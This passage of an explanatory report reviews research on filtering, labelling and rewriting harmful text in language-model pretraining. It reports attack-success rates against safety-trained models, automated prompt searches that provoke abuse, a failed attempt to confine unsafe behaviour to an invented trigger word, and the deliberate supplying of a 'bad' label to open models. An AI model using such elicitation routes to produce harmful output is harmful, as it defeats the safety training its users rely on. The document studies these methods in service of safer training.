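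The rival hypothesis is that training on manipulative text teaches a model to manipulate, or to believe the text's claims. The same experiment also supports this hypothesis. When the bad examples came only at the end of pretraining, the model chose misaligned actions more often than the unfiltered model did, both before and after post-training. Training on scripted Chinese news also made Llama 2 more favourable to China's government, and models trained on unfiltered web text produced more toxic text than those trained on filtered text.

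*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the outcome depends partly on how training presents the text. The researchers trained a Qwen 2 base model on persuasive but toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions. In some versions, the training prompt asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five instructions they tried made the model's later replies less harassing and slightly more persuasive than a comparison method did. The model had apparently learned to treat abuse as something requested rather than as its normal way of arguing. This was fine-tuning on 24,000 examples, so the effect might be weaker in pretraining.

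Both hypotheses could be true. A model that understands how a misleading argument works might be better at both writing and rejecting one, as a person might. Either way, common filters may provide a poor kind of exposure to such arguments, because they keep calm propaganda but remove some of the replies that debunk it.

No published experiment seems to have varied a pretraining filter and then measured resistance to persuasion. One unpublished study that Huang and Cai describe, *Learning to be fooled*, may come close. It tracks an OLMo 2 model through pretraining and finds that the model starts to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens. The study includes interventions, but Huang and Cai don't specify in their summary whether any of them changed a filter.

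Comparing existing models can't show how filtering affects resistance to persuasion. Before post-training, Apertus, which had a toxicity filter, capitulated less than Olmo 3, but the two also differ in their languages, data sources and training schedules. An experiment would need to give every filtered version the same post-training, because Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant behaved very differently despite sharing a base model. It should also compare answers in which the models were equally confident, and test valid corrections as well as misleading arguments.

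Testing the rival hypothesis would require measuring how persuasive the models' own writing is. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measures persuasiveness as the change in readers' ratings of a claim after they read an argument for it, which would suit this purpose.

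## Alternatives to removing the text

Developers could keep much of the text they now discard by filtering less, labelling harmful passages or rewriting them. They could also continue filtering but involve other people in setting the rules, or publish more about what the filters remove. Researchers have tested most of the technical changes, usually on small models, but have tested hardly any changes to who sets the rules or what developers publish.

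### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough computing power needs a filter at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three used a single rule, and two used the full RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline pipelines. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and then measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic collection. All three are cleaned or machine-written, so the test did not favour unfiltered training.

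Filtering helped the smallest models. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes through the sample. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner.

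Larger samples needed far more training. The table shows roughly when a billion-parameter model did better on unfiltered text than on the RefinedWeb version.

| Size of the unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

Fifteen times as much text needed about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

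Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would win at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. One version of their estimate assumes 600 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

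10^30 = 6 × parameters × (600 × parameters)

The solution is a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole pool about 42 times. No developer is likely to train one soon. The estimate is also very uncertain, since such a model would need over a billion times as much computing power as the last row of the table.

The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that the best filter becomes looser as computing power grows. Large models even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. The researchers think the text that does harm is false text that looks like good text, and that Common Crawl contains little of it. They checked this with exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and found over ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. But propaganda is rarely about subjects like astronomy,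 and the ratio could be much worse for a territorial dispute that state media dominate.

The experiment measured how well models predicted text and performed on standard benchmarks, not how they handled abuse or manipulation. The toxicity experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest that a model trained on unfiltered text would recognise abuse better but also produce more of it.

### Marking sentences as good or bad

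Labels are meant to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile:

1. Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, scored every sentence for toxicity.
2. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence on the acceptable side of a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others.
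3. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text.
4. When the model wrote, the researchers started it with the "good" marker.

Using the markers throughout training lowered the average toxicity of the model's writing to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training, and hardly changed its general ability. Filtering out the most toxic documents also reduced toxicity a good deal, but it lowered accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Adding the markers only late in training worked less well.

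The protection was incomplete. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke abuse, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds with no sign of levelling off. The model trained on the marked text also produced less varied writing. Because Detoxify both labelled the training text and judged the results, part of the improvement may reflect Detoxify's errors.

Those errors would matter less with markers than with a filter, but they wouldn't disappear. The library reader's complaint about being called a "stupid ass" would probably get a "bad" marker. The model would still learn from it, but would also learn not to write like her.

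Recent models use labels for other purposes, which at least shows that labelling works at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts each text's type, language, domain and source in front of it. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict these labels as well as the text, and after that it received them only as input. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels, including fine-grained quality scores, sped up training, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. A simple good-or-bad marker may therefore discard useful information that a classifier already provides.

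Labels also let a developer choose a style after training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports less toxic output when a prompt begins with Wikipedia's web address. This still treats Wikipedia as the standard for good writing, but a user can reverse that choice by removing the address from the prompt, an option they don't have when pages are filtered out before training.

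### Recasting harmful text as explanation

Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined labels with rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*. Classifiers scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A small Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as explanations of why the content is harmful or sensitive, in formats such as podcasts and lectures. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages. As the finished model wrote, a search procedure discarded the half of its possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

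The next table shows how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. All had received safety training and then extra training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of the safety training.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
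| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model easier to attack. Every addition after that helped, although the table doesn't separate the effect of explaining harm from the effect of adding synthetic text. Adding the tags only in post-training left attack success at about 30%. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on harmless requests. Its introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals, while its results section reports no loss of helpfulness on 300 such requests.

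In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers later compared starting the rewriting, refusals and tags at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. The base model trained only on safe text was again the least safe in ordinary use. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models, except with the search procedure on, when starting at the beginning worked best. An early start also made safe and harmful text easier to separate using the model's internal representations, which may help with recognizing harmful text. Average scores on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%.

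Neither study tested manipulation or persuasion. Recasting a propaganda article as an explanation of its tricks would resemble prebunking, which is a reason to try it. But recasting also changes the voice and sometimes which facts appear. One original page in *Safety Pretraining* describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, that shows two of the three Black victims still hanging. In the published part of the rewrite, a parent tells a child that some people "did very hurtful things to others" long ago, and the text omits the place, date and number of victims. A model trained only on such versions would learn that the subject is painful but might learn little about what happened.

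### Whether labelled harm still teaches harm

Critics object that a model may learn the harmful text and ignore the label. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on insecure code. The model wrote insecure code 16.7% of the time before fine-tuning, 83.3% after training on examples without warnings, and 76.7% after training on examples with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant.

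The experiment doesn't prove that warnings are useless. All the reported rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, too few to detect a moderate benefit. Every output from the model trained with warnings also included a warning, so a user would at least know not to trust the code. The study also concerns fine-tuning on code, not pretraining on ordinary prose.

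Another of its results favours rewriting over labelling. A model given descriptions of the security flaws, without the code, wrote insecure code 33.3% of the time. That is twice the original rate but less than half the rate with warnings. This fits the results of *Safety Pretraining*, where the explanations replaced the harmful pages instead of appearing alongside them.

Labels can also fail to confine a behaviour to the contexts where the label appears. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie unsafe behaviour to an invented word, so that a model would misbehave only when the word appeared. The model often still misbehaved when English synonyms replaced the word or when it was told that the word did not apply, although the effect varied widely between training runs. Anyone who runs an open model can also supply the "bad" label on purpose.

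### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid this problem by changing what a model has to predict. Pretraining normally rewards a model for predicting every token. In their method, the model reads toxic passages but gets no reward for predicting them:

training error = − sum of log P(token | all earlier text), over the harmless tokens only

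The toxic passage remains in the earlier text, so the model has to interpret it to predict what follows. If someone insults the library columnist and another reader objects, the model learns to predict the objection but not the insult. A second version of the method also penalises the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability.

The researchers applied both versions to the last 4 billion tokens of training for a one-billion-parameter Olmo model. About 5% of the text came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. They ran each method three times. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, both versions produced models that wrote much less toxic text, and probes on the models' internal numbers recognised toxic comments better. The advantage remained after post-training on example answers.

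Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the harmless sentences from Reddit, a control that the 4chan experiment lacked. The model did not get better at recognizing toxicity. At least in this experiment, informal language alone was not enough, and improvement required training on abusive text.

The version of the method with penalties left the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the version without them, so the penalties may discourage an informal style as well as abuse. With larger amounts of toxic text, even the milder version without penalties produced a somewhat more toxic model. The method also inherits the errors of the classifier that marks the passages. Wang and colleagues have not tried it from the start of pretraining or on manipulative text, although it seems well suited to text in which a good rebuttal follows a misleading claim.

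A related technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines unwanted knowledge to a set of parameters that a developer can delete later. In a test with Wikipedia biology articles, it removed the target knowledge and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did. It also worked better than filtering when articles were mislabelled, because the knowledge in them mostly ended up in the same parameters. Deleting the parameters would presumably also weaken the model's ability to recognise unwanted material, unless the developer kept a complete copy of the model for moderation.

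The case for removal is still strong when the aim is to withhold precise knowledge, such as the dangerous biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. Rathi and Radford found that hiding individual medical tokens did less damage to other abilities than dropping whole documents. Hiding tokens is harder with abuse or manipulation, since each word may be harmless by itself.

### Rewriting toxic sentences or deleting them

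Rewriting can raise a page's quality score without removing its prejudice. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* compared rewriting with deletion on a collection of about 100 million words, in which classifiers had marked 3.39% of sentences as toxic or hateful. In one version, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote these sentences politely while keeping their meaning, and the researchers dropped the few it could not fix. In a second version, they deleted all the marked sentences, and in a third, they deleted the same number of harmless ones.

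The measure of bias was how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Rewriting the toxic sentences slightly improved the model's grasp of grammar and basic facts but reduced bias surprisingly little. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting harmless sentences instead lowered performance by the same amount but reduced bias less, so the drop in bias did not come just from having less text.

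The researchers suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the collection. A simpler explanation is that Llama was instructed to keep the meaning of the text, and a stereotype can be reworded politely without changing its meaning. In either case, detoxifying the wording made the text more likely to pass a toxicity filter but did little to change its content.

These models are tiny, fill in missing words instead of writing text, and can take only simple tests. The researchers recommend using them to find promising methods for others to check on larger models. They did not test whether rewriting preserves a model's ability to recognise abuse.

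### Who sets the rules

A developer who keeps filtering can still reduce the bias against particular kinds of text. If a filter keeps the top-scoring 20% of each format, instead of the top 20% of the whole collection, every format keeps its original share. Comment threads are then ranked only against other comment threads. The classifier may still score the calmest threads highest, so this method doesn't remove the bias within each format.

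Developers have tested several ways of adjusting filters to the topic or type of text. Olmo 3's filter applies its cut within each topic. In the WebOrganizer experiments, results were best when the researchers fixed the mix of topics and formats before a classifier chose the pages. One of *GneissWeb*'s filters looks for pages with abnormally many or few tokens for their length, and adjusts for the category of text. None of these developers reports a separate threshold for opinion or debate.

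Combining classifiers can make a filter looser or stricter. Suppose two classifiers each pass 20% of opinion pages and their decisions are independent. A rule that accepts a page if either classifier passes it keeps 36% of them, while a rule that requires both keeps 4%. Nemotron-CC uses the looser rule for quality. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a mixed system for text in Indian languages, which adds up many signals but also has separate checks that can reject a page whatever its total. *Safety Pretraining* uses the higher of two harm scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

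A second filter can also correct the first. In O'Brien and colleagues' project, a keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents for the last stage of pretraining. When a classifier rechecked the documents the list had caught, the share removed fell to 4.96%. A developer could use the C4 word list the same way, so that a page with a single "ass" would be rechecked instead of automatically deleted.

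The second classifier would need to distinguish text that does harm from text that discusses it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier with separate categories for the two. But for ideological harm, it found only 57% of the pages that a language model had labeled toxic, and 36% of the pages it flagged were false alarms by the same labels, so it would be a poor guide to political text.

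The two studies by Sap and colleagues suggest that telling raters which dialect they are reading may reduce dialect bias more than hiring more varied raters. Averaging the ratings also hides minority views. If one rater in ten recognises a reclaimed slur as friendly and the other nine call it offensive, the classifier learns that the post is 90% offensive. Developers could also ask raters to weigh the harm of removing a text as well as the harm of keeping it, as in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. But the researchers used the answers to audit existing filters, not to train a new one.

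Consulting affected groups remains a proposal, since no developer appears to have documented a pretraining filter that such groups helped to design. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, come closest to sharing the decision, having built a Dutch collection with archives, dataset maintainers and website owners who had given permission. However, this consults the people who control the text rather than those it describes. The team also left out Reddit and most of Common Crawl, partly to avoid "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions", and so lost much informal argument as well. It kept digitised works at least 100 years old, although these surely contain outdated opinions too.

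### What developers disclose

Outsiders can contest a filter only if they know what it removes. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template mostly covers where the data came from. For filtering, developers give a general description of their measures to avoid or remove illegal content, such as keyword lists and classifiers. They do not have to describe their quality filters, thresholds or removal rates, or explain why they removed lawful text. A filter could therefore halve the share of comment sections in the training data without the summary mentioning it.

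The developers of Apertus and SmolLM3, two open model families, have published summaries in this format. The Apertus technical report gives more detail than the template requires, describing a toxicity classifier and a 5% cut in each language. Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey that other technical reports are vaguer. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026, the section on safety filtering mentions only the removal of duplicates and "automated filtering" for personal data and for sexual and other unsuitable content. It names no classifier or threshold, and promises more specific detection of individual harms in future.

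Maini and colleagues propose a safety report card for every new dataset, showing how the texts score for harm and how many phrases from various harmful categories occur per million tokens. They published one for their own data. Because a report card describes only the text that remains, it would not show which opinions or whose writing a filter had removed. To show that, a developer would have to publish the share of each kind of text before and after filtering.

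Disclosure could help people game the filters. A propagandist who has the word list can avoid the words on it, and one who has the classifier can reword an article until it passes. But imitating Wikipedia got some failing pages past the educational classifiers, and that requires no inside knowledge. Secrecy would therefore protect a filter only against more precise attacks.

The risk also depends on what a developer publishes. Most readers would learn a good deal about a filter from a table showing that it kept 8% of comment sections and 30% of essays, while a propagandist would learn little that isn't already obvious. Exact keyword lists and classifier weights are more useful to an attacker, but a developer could give those to independent auditors instead of publishing them.
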